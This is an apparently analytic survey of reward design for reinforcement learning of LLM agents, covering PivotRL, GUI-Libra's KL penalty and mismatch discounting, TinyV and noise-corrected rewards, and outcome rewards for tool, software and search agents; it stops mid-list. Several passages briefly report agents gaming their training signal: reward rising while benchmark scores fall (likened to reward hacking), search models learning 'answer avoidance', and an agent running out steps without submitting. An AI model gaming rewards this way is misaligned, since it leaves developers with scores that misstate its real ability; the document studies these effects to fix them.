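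The verifier may have little to do with PivotRL's advantage over SFT in preserving unrelated skills. *PivotRL* reports that exact match did no better than SFT at this in preliminary experiments, which would suggest that the choice of reward matters, but it gives no scores for the comparison. The method also differs from SFT in learning from the model's own samples and in using a KL penalty, and either could protect other skills whatever the reward. *PivotRL* cites earlier research which found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting. It also offers a theoretical argument that the verifier reward helps, based on how that reward redistributes probability among actions.

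*Nemotron 3 Super* reports that, at a larger scale, reinforcement learning in a single environment led to severe regressions on other benchmarks, which NVIDIA avoided by training on all its environments together. The report does not tie the regressions to PivotRL, and says that PivotRL avoided the degradation that SFT causes. But NVIDIA trained the model on PivotRL's turns alongside mathematics, chat and many other tasks, so the results do not confirm that PivotRL is safe to use alone.

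### The cost compared with full-episode training

The researchers compared PivotRL with full-episode training on SWE-bench Verified, counting how many turns the model had to generate before it reached 32.67%.

| | PivotRL | Full-episode training |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per training step | 1,024 single actions | 512 whole episodes |
| Turns per sample | 1 | 12 to 25 |
| Steps needed | 130 | About 72 |
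| Total turns | About 133,000 | About 542,000 |

To reach the target of 32.67%, PivotRL needed about a quarter of the turns and, on the same number of machines, less than a fifth of the time. That target was PivotRL's best score, so the comparison covers only the turns and time needed to reach it and does not establish that the two methods have the same ceiling. SFT on the expert trajectories had reached 37.40% without generating any turns during training.

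PivotRL's total also excludes the samples used to find the pivots. If the researchers took eight samples per candidate, as NVIDIA now recommends, profiling just the 87,718 turns that survived the filter would have required about 702,000 samples, more than the whole full-episode run.

A team could profile fewer turns, since 130 steps with 64 states each use at most 8,320 different pivots. If 29% of candidates remain after removing the 71% that give no signal, the team would have to profile about 29,000 candidates to find that many pivots. At eight samples each, this brings PivotRL's total to around 363,000 turns and reduces the saving from a factor of four to about 1.5. The difficulty threshold would remove more candidates and raise the total further.

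However, a developer can reuse the pivots in later runs with the same starting model, and profiling is easy to divide among many machines. If the verifier reads only the tool's name, profiling doesn't require a working copy of the software project. PivotRL needs expert trajectories, which full-episode training does not, but these often already exist after SFT, in which case the developer doesn't have to collect them.

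### Separating the verifier from the filter

PivotRL changes both the reward and the choice of turns, so its overall results cannot show how much good comes from accepting more actions. For that, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to measure what they contribute. These are the τ²-Bench scores:

| Reward | All turns | Pivots only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.34% | Not tested |
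| Verifier | 59.68% | 63.81% |

*PivotRL* presents this as removing one component at a time, but the exact-match run lacks both the verifier and the filter. The 6.47-point difference between that run and the full method is therefore the combined effect of both changes. Replacing exact match with the verifier while training on all turns added 2.34 points, and then restricting training to pivots added another 4.13.

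The table shows that the filter helps when the verifier is in place, and that the verifier helps a little without the filter. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that both changes are necessary. The table has no result for exact match on pivots alone, which might have scored anywhere from below 57% to nearly 64%. If it scored close to 64%, the verifier would hardly matter once a trainer had chosen good turns, whereas a score near 57% would mean that the filter depends on the verifier for its effect.

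Because the filter depends on the reward, that test could be run in two ways. The trainer could keep the pivots the verifier selected, but some would produce no signal under exact match, because the model succeeds there only by doing something the expert did not. Or the trainer could profile every turn again under exact match, which would select a different set of turns.

Most of PivotRL's improvement on this benchmark requires neither change. Exact match on unfiltered turns raised the score from 44.35% to 57.34%, two-thirds of the full method's gain, and SFT raised it slightly more. One would expect this if the expert's action is usually good and the model starts out much worse than the expert.

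The scores for the three kinds of customer service vary more than the averages suggest:

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.00% | 54.39% | 28.65% |
| SFT | 51.33% | 58.19% | 65.79% |
| Verifier, all turns | 58.00% | 63.74% | 57.31% |
| Verifier, pivots only | 58.67% | 69.01% | 63.74% |

The filter made almost no difference in the airline domain but added more than five points in each of the other two domains. SFT remained the best method for telecoms. The results vary widely, and without repeated training runs we can't tell how much of that variation is chance, so 2.34 points on one benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier helps. The result also applies only to the particular verifier used. If that was the argument comparison in NVIDIA's software, the experiment measured the benefit of a more forgiving match. A verifier that recognized entirely different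 but equally good actions might have helped more or made more mistakes.

*PivotRL* defines the miss rate but reports no value for it in any domain, though a direct count of rejected actions would have been informative. The researchers must have had most of the data, because profiling produced sampled actions and verdicts for every candidate turn. They could have found the miss rate by comparing each accepted action with the recording.

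### Use in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

No group outside NVIDIA and its Berkeley collaborators appears to have published a replication of PivotRL, but NVIDIA has used it to train at least two of its open-weight Nemotron models.

For Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, NVIDIA applied PivotRL to programming, search, terminal use and conversational tool use. *PivotRL* gives the scores before and after the stage of reinforcement learning that included it:

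| Benchmark | After SFT | After the stage with PivotRL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.87% | 61.33% | 48.46 |
| τ²-Bench | 48.00% | 64.00% | 16.00 |
| BrowseComp | 13.03% | 25.04% | 12.01 |
| Terminal-Bench 1.1 Core | 23.33% | 34.17% | 10.84 |

These gains are large, but PivotRL was only one part of that stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists 21 environments and 37 datasets, including mathematics, science, safety and puzzles. In one exercise, the model wrote a complete software fix in a single step, which is much closer to the final task than choosing the right tool. The 48-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is therefore especially hard to attribute to PivotRL, which added 13.60 points in the controlled experiment with a smaller model.

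NVIDIA then trained the model on full episodes of software tasks in a separate stage, in which it worked on real projects and earned a reward if its fix passed the tests. The single-step exercises were partly preparation for this stage. The finished model scored 60.47% on SWE-bench Verified, no higher than after the PivotRL stage, although NVIDIA may not have run the two evaluations in the same way.

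*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from June on a larger model, describes a more selective use of the method. NVIDIA first trained a set of specialist models, called teachers, and then trained a single student to assign similar probabilities to theirs when continuing text that the student had written. PivotRL helped to train three of the teachers:

- **Software:** PivotRL came between SFT and full-episode training, in which the model could take up to 200 turns and hidden tests decided the reward.
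- **Terminal use:** NVIDIA profiled the turns again whenever accuracy stopped rising, which deals with the problem of pivots that become too easy.
- **Conversational tool use:** NVIDIA added more tasks in which each step depends on the one before, to discourage the agent from ending conversations too early.

NVIDIA trained the search teacher with SFT on trajectories that showed how to manage a long history of search results. The earlier model had learned search partly through PivotRL, but its training had not covered this skill.

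The student's training also borrowed from PivotRL. For most agent tasks, the student generated one turn at a time from a recorded state, because long episodes delayed the much shorter reasoning exercises in the same batch. The teachers' probabilities provided the training signal, so no verifier had to judge the action. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the results as relatively good and leaves open whether full episodes would improve them.

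Two reports from October 2026 continue both lines of work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes profiling rewards before reinforcement learning begins, much as PivotRL does. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes training a smaller model, meant to run on local machines, with full-episode GRPO on software tasks and on tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other programs. The tool training used a simulated server in place of the real tools and raised the model's score on 500 public tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark from about 48 to 56.

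## Keeping the match but discounting its rejections

A developer without a dependable verifier can keep rewarding matches at full strength but penalize mismatches more gently, because a mismatch is weaker evidence that an action is wrong than a match is that it is right. This approach still requires only the recordings.

Yang and colleagues used this principle to train their GUI-Libra phone and web agents. Researchers working on mathematics have developed two other fixes for a checker that rejects too many correct answers. One uses a small model to recheck rejected answers, and the other adjusts the training update for an estimated rate of false rejections.

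### What counts as a match on a screen

In Yang and colleagues' formal definition of partial verifiability, a reward of 1 guarantees that the action is in `M(s)`, but an action with a reward of 0 may also be in `M(s)`. For example, if the expert opens a phone's settings by tapping an icon, GUI-Libra can reach the same screen by opening the app by name, but it gets a reward of 0 because that is a different type of action.

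The reward they use in practice is somewhat looser than exact match:

`reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × (type × value × location)`

Each of the three parts scores 1 or 0. The action type, such as a click or a swipe, must match the expert's. The value, usually typed text, passes if its word-level F1 score against the expert's text is above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the model's words that the expert used with the share of the expert's words that the model used. A click passes if it lands inside a box around the element the expert clicked. The program multiplies the three parts, so failing any of them removes all the credit except the 0.1 for format.

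The box prevents a common false rejection, since two clicks on the same button rarely have the same coordinates. The text rule is riskier. In the Pritzker Prize example, the wrong query about Renzo Piano scores 0.6 and passes, while the good query about the Sydney Opera House scores 0.18 and fails. A match is therefore less reliable than the definition implies, at least for typed text.

### From matching steps to finishing tasks

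A high match rate on recorded steps is useful only if it leads to finished tasks. Yang and colleagues connect the two with a lower bound on the agent's success rate:

`J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M_off − η)`

- `J` is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- `H` is the maximum number of steps.
- `M_off` is the average probability that the agent takes the demonstrated action in a recorded state. The subscript stands for "offline", meaning measured on recordings.
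- `η` is the average probability that it takes some other acceptable action in those states.
- `C` measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and states, between how often the agent reaches a state and how often that state appears in the recordings.

The quantity in brackets is the chance of an unacceptable action in a recorded state. Multiplying it by `C` allows for the agent spending more time in states where it does badly, and multiplying by `H` adds up the risk over the whole task. The proof assumes that a task fails only if the agent takes an unacceptable action, and that the agent reaches only recorded states.

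Suppose a task allows ten steps and `C` is 1.5. Before training, the agent takes the demonstrated action 70% of the time and another acceptable action 28% of the time, so 2% of its actions are bad. The bound guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 10 × 1.5 × 0.02, or 70%. Training then raises the match rate to 90% but lowers the share of acceptable alternatives to 6%, so 4% of actions are now bad. The guaranteed success rate drops to 40%, although a developer who looked only at the match rate would see a 20-point improvement.

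The bound explains how this can happen, but it is too loose to predict real success rates. Yang and colleagues allow agents 20 steps in their tests on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone. Since `C` is at least 1, the bound is then positive only if fewer than 5% of actions are bad. Their best model matches 64% of steps on a corrected version of AndroidControl, a benchmark of recorded phone use. About 31 of the remaining 36 points would have to be acceptable alternatives for the bound to be positive. The bound also does not account for real agents' ability to recover from a bad step, for instance by pressing the back button.

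### Why a KL penalty helps

Neither `C` nor `η` is visible in the recordings. Yang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty keeps both under control by holding the agent near a reference model, in this case the one produced by SFT. If the KL divergence from that model is at most `ε` in every state, then:

`C ≤ C_ref + H × √(2ε) / d_min`

`η ≤ δ + √(ε/2)`

Here `C_ref` is the reference model's value of `C`, `d_min` is the frequency of the rarest recorded state, and `δ` is the average probability the reference model gives to anything other than the demonstrated action.

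The first inequality gives a numerically weak bound. If each of the 40,000 steps used for reinforcement learning had its own state, `d_min` would be at most 1/40,000. With 20 steps and `ε` at 0.01, the last term would then exceed 100,000. The second inequality limits the use of good alternatives, which makes the match rate a more consistent indicator of success but doesn't make the agent more successful. In practice, the penalty may also protect alternatives, because an exact-match reward lowers their probability and the penalty discourages any large change from the SFT model, including that decrease.

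The experiments offer better support than the inequalities do. The table follows a 3-billion-parameter model through training. Its AndroidControl columns cover tests in which the model was given only the overall goal, and they show the share of recorded steps on which one attempt, or at least one of four, matched the corrected record.

| Training | AndroidControl, one attempt | AndroidControl, four attempts | AndroidWorld |
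|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 50.8% | 3.5% |
| SFT | 44.5% | 64.6% | 13.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO with no KL penalty | 49.8% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO with β = 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO with β = 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 20.0% |

Most of the improvement on AndroidWorld came before the penalty was added. SFT, which in this project gave extra weight to the action's words and coordinates, added 9.5 points, and GRPO without a penalty added another 8.7. A light penalty then added 3.5 points, while heavier penalties did no better than no penalty. AndroidWorld had 115 usable tasks, so 3.5 points is four tasks. Yang and colleagues found the same four-task gain when they repeated the comparison after ordinary SFT, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

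Without the penalty, GRPO raised the score for a single attempt but lowered the score for four, so the model was concentrating on fewer options. With β at 0.001, both scores rose. Yang and colleagues also found that training reward climbed at much the same rate with or without the penalty, but performance on both benchmarks later declined without it. They compare this to reward hacking.

The researchers compared AndroidControl and AndroidWorld scores for models saved at different points in training to see whether the penalty makes recorded scores more informative. A correlation of 1 would mean the two scores rose and fell in perfect proportion.

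| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (of scores) | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Spearman correlation (of ranks) | 0.83 | 0.53 |

This agrees with the theory, but the sample is small. The reported significance levels imply about 14 saved models in each group, and a standard test of the difference between 0.89 and 0.63 gives a p-value of about 0.11. Even that test assumes the saved models are independent, but many come from the same training run.

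By contrast, Yang and colleagues trained models to click on a described element, a task with one step and one correct target. Scores on two such benchmarks rose steadily and levelled off, and their correlation was about 0.98 without a KL penalty. The penalty seems to matter when a task has many steps and many acceptable actions, as most agent tasks do.

### Shrinking the penalty for a mismatch

The KL penalty treats matches and mismatches alike. The second part of the method, success-adaptive negative gradient scaling, changes only the mismatches. For each group of sampled actions, the trainer computes `p`, the share that match the demonstration, and a factor:

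`λ_g = min(λ_0 + κ × p, 1)`

It multiplies every negative advantage in the group by `λ_g` and leaves the positive ones unchanged. The constants `λ_0` and `κ` determine how large the discount is and how it changes as matches become more common.

With one match among eight samples, the match has an advantage of +2.65 and each mismatch has −0.38. For the 4-billion-parameter model, `λ_0` = 0.5 and `κ` = 1.5 give a factor of 0.69, which shrinks each mismatch's advantage from −0.38 to −0.26. When three or more samples match, the factor reaches 1 and mismatches are no longer discounted.

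The reasoning is that a model which usually chooses the demonstrated action has probably learned the step, so its mismatches are more likely to be real errors. This is plausible, but a low match rate may mean either that the state allows many good actions or that the model is bad at this step. The rule also doesn't reduce the penalty on a good alternative when that penalty is largest. If seven of eight samples match and the eighth is a good alternative, that action has an advantage of −2.65, and a positive `κ` leaves the penalty at full size.

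Yang and colleagues chose different constants for each model. Applying the formula to groups of eight gives these factors:

| Matches among eight samples | 3B | 4B | 7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |

For the 3B and 7B models, the method has little effect because it shrinks penalties by about 4% in one kind of group. For the 7B model, `κ` is negative, so the discount applies when the model almost always matches, contrary to the reasoning above. Yang and colleagues warn that the scaling is sensitive to its settings, so they left it out of their other ablations.

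They tested the scaling directly on the 4B model. It raised success on AndroidWorld from 39.1% to 42.6%, again a difference of four tasks. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on locally hosted websites, it raised success from 22.2% to 24.4%. Other scores in the paper allow a rough comparison for two other model sizes, assuming that, as with the 4B model, the main results include the scaling and the other ablations do not.

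| Without scaling → with scaling | 3B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, goal only | 55.8% → 57.3% | 59.8% → 62.3% | 65.6% → 64.3% |
| AndroidControl, with step-by-step instructions | 89.5% → 85.9% | 87.7% → 86.4% | 88.7% → 88.9% |
| AndroidWorld | 25.2% → 25.2% | 39.1% → 42.6% | Not reported → 42.6% |

Only the 4B model clearly benefits, and it also has the largest discount. This could mean that a substantial discount works, or that one of several small, noisy comparisons came out well by chance.

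In another test on the 3B model, constant factors of 0.75 and 0.9 gave 19.1% and 20.0% on AndroidWorld, compared with 25.2% for the adaptive rule. However, all seven scores listed for the adaptive rule are identical to those of the β = 0.001 run in the KL ablation, which should not have used any scaling. The comparison may therefore be between a constant discount and no discount, in which case discounting every mismatch equally hurt performance.

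A smaller penalty also never directly trains the model to choose a good alternative. The positive advantages still raise the probability of the expert's action, and since probabilities must sum to 1, the combined probability of the other actions has to fall. Scaling down the penalty can only slow the alternative's decline.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

A trainer could instead recheck each rejected output. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, first measured how many rejections in mathematics training were mistaken. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 problems, four times each, and scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker that recognizes some equivalent expressions but not all. They then gave the rejected answers to two larger language models and counted an answer as correct only if both accepted it.

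Of 226,000 rejected answers, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one error. They did not check answers that the two models had judged incorrect, so the true share of correct answers could be higher. Answers containing ordinary language caused the most wrongful rejections, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

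The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, so it also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepts.

TinyV is a small language model that re-examines an answer only after the rule has rejected it. If TinyV finds the answer equivalent to the reference, the reward changes from 0 to 1. An answer that the rule accepts keeps its reward, so TinyV can correct false rejections but not false acceptances, and it may introduce new false acceptances. Using TinyV in training raised pass rates by up to 10% on a set of hard-to-check questions that Xu and colleagues compiled.

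In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that TinyV improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%. They note that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. A similar design in the survey, which applies a rule first and a model second, improved results by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. xVerify was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

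### Correcting for a known false-rejection rate

A second opinion on every rejection takes computing time. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose to estimate how often the checker errs and correct the training update as a whole. Their approach starts from a simple model of errors, which El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also use. The checker rejects each correct answer with probability `f_rej` and accepts each wrong one with probability `f_acc`. If `r_true` is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average observed reward is:

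`E[r] = f_acc + (1 − f_acc − f_rej) × r_true`

Solving for `r_true` gives a corrected reward whose average is right:

`r_corrected = (r − f_acc) / (1 − f_acc − f_rej)`

Cai and colleagues call this type of repair a backward correction. It requires both error rates and becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

Their forward correction needs only the false-rejection rate. A weighting with this property follows from the same model of errors:

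- If the checker accepts the answer, its weight is `f_rej`.
- If the checker rejects the answer, its weight is `f_rej − 1`.

Suppose the checker rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. An accepted answer gets a weight of +0.3 and a rejected one gets −0.7. Correct answers are accepted 70% of the time, so their average weight is 0. Wrong answers are always rejected, so their weight is always −0.7. More generally, correct answers average 0 and wrong ones average −(1 − `f_acc` − `f_rej`). As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, the false-acceptance rate changes the size of the gap but not its direction, so the trainer doesn't have to know that rate.

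Cai and colleagues estimate `f_rej` during training by sending about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the rule accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. The small model rechecks 60 of those 600 and finds 15 correct, which suggests about 150 of the 600 were correct. If all 400 accepted answers were correct, the false-rejection rate is 150 / (400 + 150), or about 27%.

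With a reward that has only two values, both formulas rescale the reward and add a constant. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that this does not change GRPO's advantages. Correcting the raw rewards would therefore have no effect, so the trainer has to apply the correction after computing the advantages.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction, in a test where rejections depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule. El Mansouri and colleagues measured both rates on a labelled sample and corrected for them, gaining up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming when the reward came from a trained reward model.

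Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a case where the forward correction fails. They replaced half of the reference answers with wrong answers generated by a model, so the errors depended on the question. Training with the correction did about as well as plain GRPO and ended more than three points below training on clean data. Gupta and Joshi add that the correction failed even with the true error rates. For an agent, a bad demonstration is the equivalent of a wrong reference answer, and discounting mismatches would not fix it either.

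### From answers to actions

Gupta and Joshi searched work up to September 2026 and found no studies that trained agents to test how verifier errors affect them. To judge whether either mathematical repair would work for agent actions, we therefore have to rely largely on reasoning from the repairs' assumptions.

The correction by Cai and colleagues assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. This is doubtful even in mathematics, where Gupta and Joshi report that mistaken rejections tend to cluster among answers to the same question. It is false for exact match on agent actions. If the expert typed `ls -R /dirpath`, exact match always accepts that command and always rejects the correct alternative `find /dirpath -print`.

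If the model uses these two commands equally often, the false-rejection rate is 50%. The forward weights are +0.5 for the expert's command and −0.5 for every other command, including both `find` and the wrong command, `ls -r /dirpath`. The two good commands average 0, as expected from the formula, but the model still learns to prefer the expert's command and avoid `find`. A correct estimate of the rate cannot fix this, because the trainer applies the same rate to every rejected action. Yang and colleagues' factor has the same limitation within each group.

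The large gain under format-dependent rejections is the best reason to expect some benefit anyway, since those rejections were not random either. But a model that writes 12/36 where the checker wants 1/3 can change the format and keep the answer, whereas an agent that stops using `find` loses an alternative way of doing the task.

A second opinion avoids this problem because it considers each action separately, so it could accept `find` and still reject `ls -r`. TinyV, however, only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. An agent's action may do something different from the expert's, such as running a failing test instead of opening its file. To accept such an action, the small model would have to judge whether it helps with the task, which is as hard as the verifiers' job in *PivotRL*.

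The balance of errors could also be worse for agents. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sampled actions match the demonstration, 100 are acceptable alternatives and 600 are wrong. A small model that wrongly accepts 10% of bad actions would reward 60 of them and recover at most 100 acceptable alternatives. The trainer would lose much of the reliability that made matching attractive.

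## Scoring the outcome instead of the action

An outcome reward scores only the result of the whole task, so nobody has to work out which actions belong in `M(s)`. An agent repairing a failing test gets the same reward for a working repair whether it lists the project's files with `find`, with `ls -R` or not at all.

The developer still has to recognise a good result. For tool use, this usually means checking what the agent changed in a database. For software, it means running tests, and for search, it means comparing the final answer with a reference.

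### Checking what the agent changed

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-Bench, scores customer service agents by their effect on a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a goal state that an annotator specified. Lookups don't change the database, so the agent can do them in any order. According to *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for studying agent evaluation, the benchmark also checks whether the agent told the customer certain facts, such as a price.

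*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) was an early demonstration that such checks can be used to train agents, not only to test them. The agent was trained in AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps for email, payments, shopping and other everyday tasks. Each task comes with tests that check whether the agent made the requested changes, made no others, and gave the right final answer when one was required. The reward was the share of tests passed.

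A 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 24 scenarios, without any expert actions, outscored OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points. The agent also developed habits that no test checked for. It consulted the apps' documentation about 60% more often than before training, and gave up after a failed call about a third as often.

*StateForge* uses a similar reward, with an explicit penalty for side effects:

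`R_goal = correct changes / (required changes + unrequested changes)`

The penalty for an unrequested change is based on the number of values it affects. If the task is to update Alice's address, an agent that does only this scores 1. If it also overwrites Bob's address, it scores 0.5, and if it updates Bob's address instead of Alice's, it scores 0. The full reward weights this score at 90% and correct formatting at 10%.

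Reinforcement learning with this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-Bench from 85.33% to 91.17%, after SFT had added less than a point. A 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 90.57% to 91.74%. On the two other benchmarks, both models gained less than a point.

The benefit doesn't always carry over to other tasks. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on retail tasks with an all-or-nothing outcome reward. GRPO raised its success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks from 42.6% to 51.3%, but its success rate on airline tasks fell from 32% to 28%. The share of airline tasks it solved in all four attempts fell from 20% to 4%.

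### Running the software's tests

For software tasks, the trainer runs the project's tests only after the agent submits a fix. The self-play version of SWE-RL and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* both score fixes this way. A fix that passes earns the reward even if it shares no text with the developers' own fix. Tests can still reject a correct fix, for instance by checking for an error message whose wording the task never specified.

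Some software tasks have no tests to run. *CodeScout* (2026) trains an agent to find the code that needs changing. It compares the files, modules and functions the agent names with a reference list, and the reward is the sum of the F1 scores for the three categories. When the developers trained a 14-billion-parameter model, rewards fell almost to zero because the agent kept using up its allotted steps without submitting an answer. They added a bonus for finishing on the last permitted step.

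### Scoring a search agent's answer

*Search-R1* (2025) established the standard design for search agents. The model alternates between reasoning and searching, and earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the reference. The paper reports average relative improvements of 41% and 20% for two models over systems that retrieve documents without this training.

Exact match can still reject a correct answer, so later projects have tried F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the question is who designed the Sydney Opera House, and the reference answer is "Jørn Utzon":

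| Answer | Correct | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jørn Utzon | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Jørn Oberg Utzon | Yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| Jan Utzon (the architect's son) | No | 0 | 0.5 |

F1 recovers most of the credit for the architect's full name, but it also gives half credit for naming the wrong person.

Two studies from 2026 differ on which reward trains a better agent. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues used the *Search-R1* setting to test exact match, F1, and a version of F1 that subtracts 0.1 if the agent never searches and 0.1 if it never answers. Jayadas and colleagues also tested exact match and F1, along with a version of F1 that gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. Both studies used the same seven sets of questions, and the table shows the average share of answers that matched the reference exactly.

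| Study and model size | Exact match | F1 | F1 with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 7B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 42.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, 3B | 29.7% | 28.8% | 32.1% |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8B | 27.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |

With plain F1, the larger models developed what Xu and colleagues call answer avoidance. The models' overall scores dropped sharply because they stopped giving answers, while the answers they did give stayed about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward giving 0 to both missing and wrong answers. But exact match does the same, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The small penalties prevented the drop, and F1 then did better than exact match.

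The 0.8B model had the opposite problem. On questions that require several linked facts, it failed to complete 22.8% of its attempts after training with exact match, compared with 12.7% after F1 and 5.0% after the adjusted F1. Among attempts that made two searches and finished, the model trained with exact match was the most accurate. The reward seems to have had more effect on whether the model finished than on how well it answered.

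The training algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO, under which exact match probably gave every answer in many groups a reward of zero, while Xu and colleagues used PPO, which does not compare answers within a group. Model size alone does not explain the disagreement, because Jayadas and colleagues cite an earlier comparison at 7B in which F1 did better. Their result is also less secure than it appears in the table, because exact match came last under two of three random seeds, instead of all three, when they let each run continue to its full length.

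A language model can judge answers by meaning instead of wording. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced F1 with verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model, and performance improved substantially across three runs. Flash-Lite's verdicts matched those of the stronger Gemini model that graded the final test 97.62% of the time. The two models are closely related, which may favour an agent trained on the cheaper one's verdicts, but the researchers checked 100 of the stronger model's decisions by hand and found close agreement.

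Wan and colleagues found that a small reward for giving any answer made almost no difference. This is compatible with the large effect of the penalties in the other study, since an incentive to answer should matter mainly when an agent has stopped answering.

All of these rewards suit questions with short, definite answers. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that research a question over many steps, notes that word-matching rewards work poorly for questions that are open-ended or have several answers.

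### The cost of full episodes

The first objection to outcome rewards is the computation needed to run every task to the end. In AppWorld, an attempt can take 40 exchanges with the software, and the tasks in *StateForge* average 69 tool calls. In *PivotRL*'s comparison on software tasks, full-episode training generated about four times as many turns as PivotRL to reach the same score, not counting the computation used to choose pivots.

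The model also learns nothing from many of these attempts. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, a Scale AI report, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) say that more than 85% of their agent's attempts did not fully solve the task. With an all-or-nothing reward, most groups would have contained only failures.

One study used partial credit instead of an all-or-nothing reward. A language model checked each attempt against a list of essential steps, and an attempt that completed three out of five earned 0.6. The share of test tasks on which the agent met at least 75% of the criteria rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The study reports no run with an all-or-nothing reward, so the benefit of partial credit is unclear. Some items on the list also asked whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, which limits the agent's freedom to take another route.

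Developers can give partial credit without requiring a particular sequence of actions by scoring the share of tests passed, as in AppWorld, or the share of correct changes, as in *StateForge*. They can also choose tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds. Wan and colleagues sampled 256 attempts at each question and kept 5,512 questions of intermediate difficulty. This improved training, but sampling the questions they kept took 1.4 million attempts.

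Against these costs, the developer saves the expense of collecting expert trajectories.

### Correct steps in failed episodes

The second objection is that scoring the outcome can penalize correct actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 20 actions and then fails a unit test. A final reward of 0 penalizes all 20 equally, even if 19 were right. In that case, the outcome check correctly rejects the result but also rejects 19 correct actions.

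How much harm this does depends on the other attempts. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a jacket for a large one, and the model makes four attempts. Attempts A and B make the exchange without checking the stock, and happen to succeed. Attempts C and D sensibly check the stock, but then order a medium by mistake. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so every step in A and B has an advantage of +1, and every step in C and D, including the stock check, has an advantage of −1.

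| Step | Attempts that include it | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the customer's account | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| 2. Open order 4417 | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| 3. Check that a large is in stock | C, D | −2 |
| 4. Exchange the jacket for a large | A, B | +2 |
| 4. Exchange the jacket for a medium | C, D | −2 |
| 5. Tell the customer that the exchange is complete | A, B, C, D | 0 |

Training discourages the stock check as strongly as the mistaken exchange. It doesn't discourage the first two steps, because they appear in successes and failures alike. If the link between the stock check and failure is a coincidence, then over many attempts the check will appear in enough successes to offset the penalty. More attempts won't fix the problem if agents tend to take a useful step when an attempt is already going badly.

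*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems with a tool. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model without the tool. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

In the version of GRPO studied, the combined credit for tool calls in a group is provably negative exactly when incorrect attempts contain more tool-call text per turn than correct ones. This can happen even if most attempts succeed. Models often retry after an error, and retries are more common in attempts that end in failure, so a successful recovery can receive the same penalty as the original mistake. The training code also gave longer attempts more weight, which turned the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

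The remedy they propose has three parts:

- If the average advantage of a group's tool calls is negative, the trainer adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average up to zero.
- The trainer compares the rewards of attempts with and without the tool, and encourages whichever choice did better on that question.
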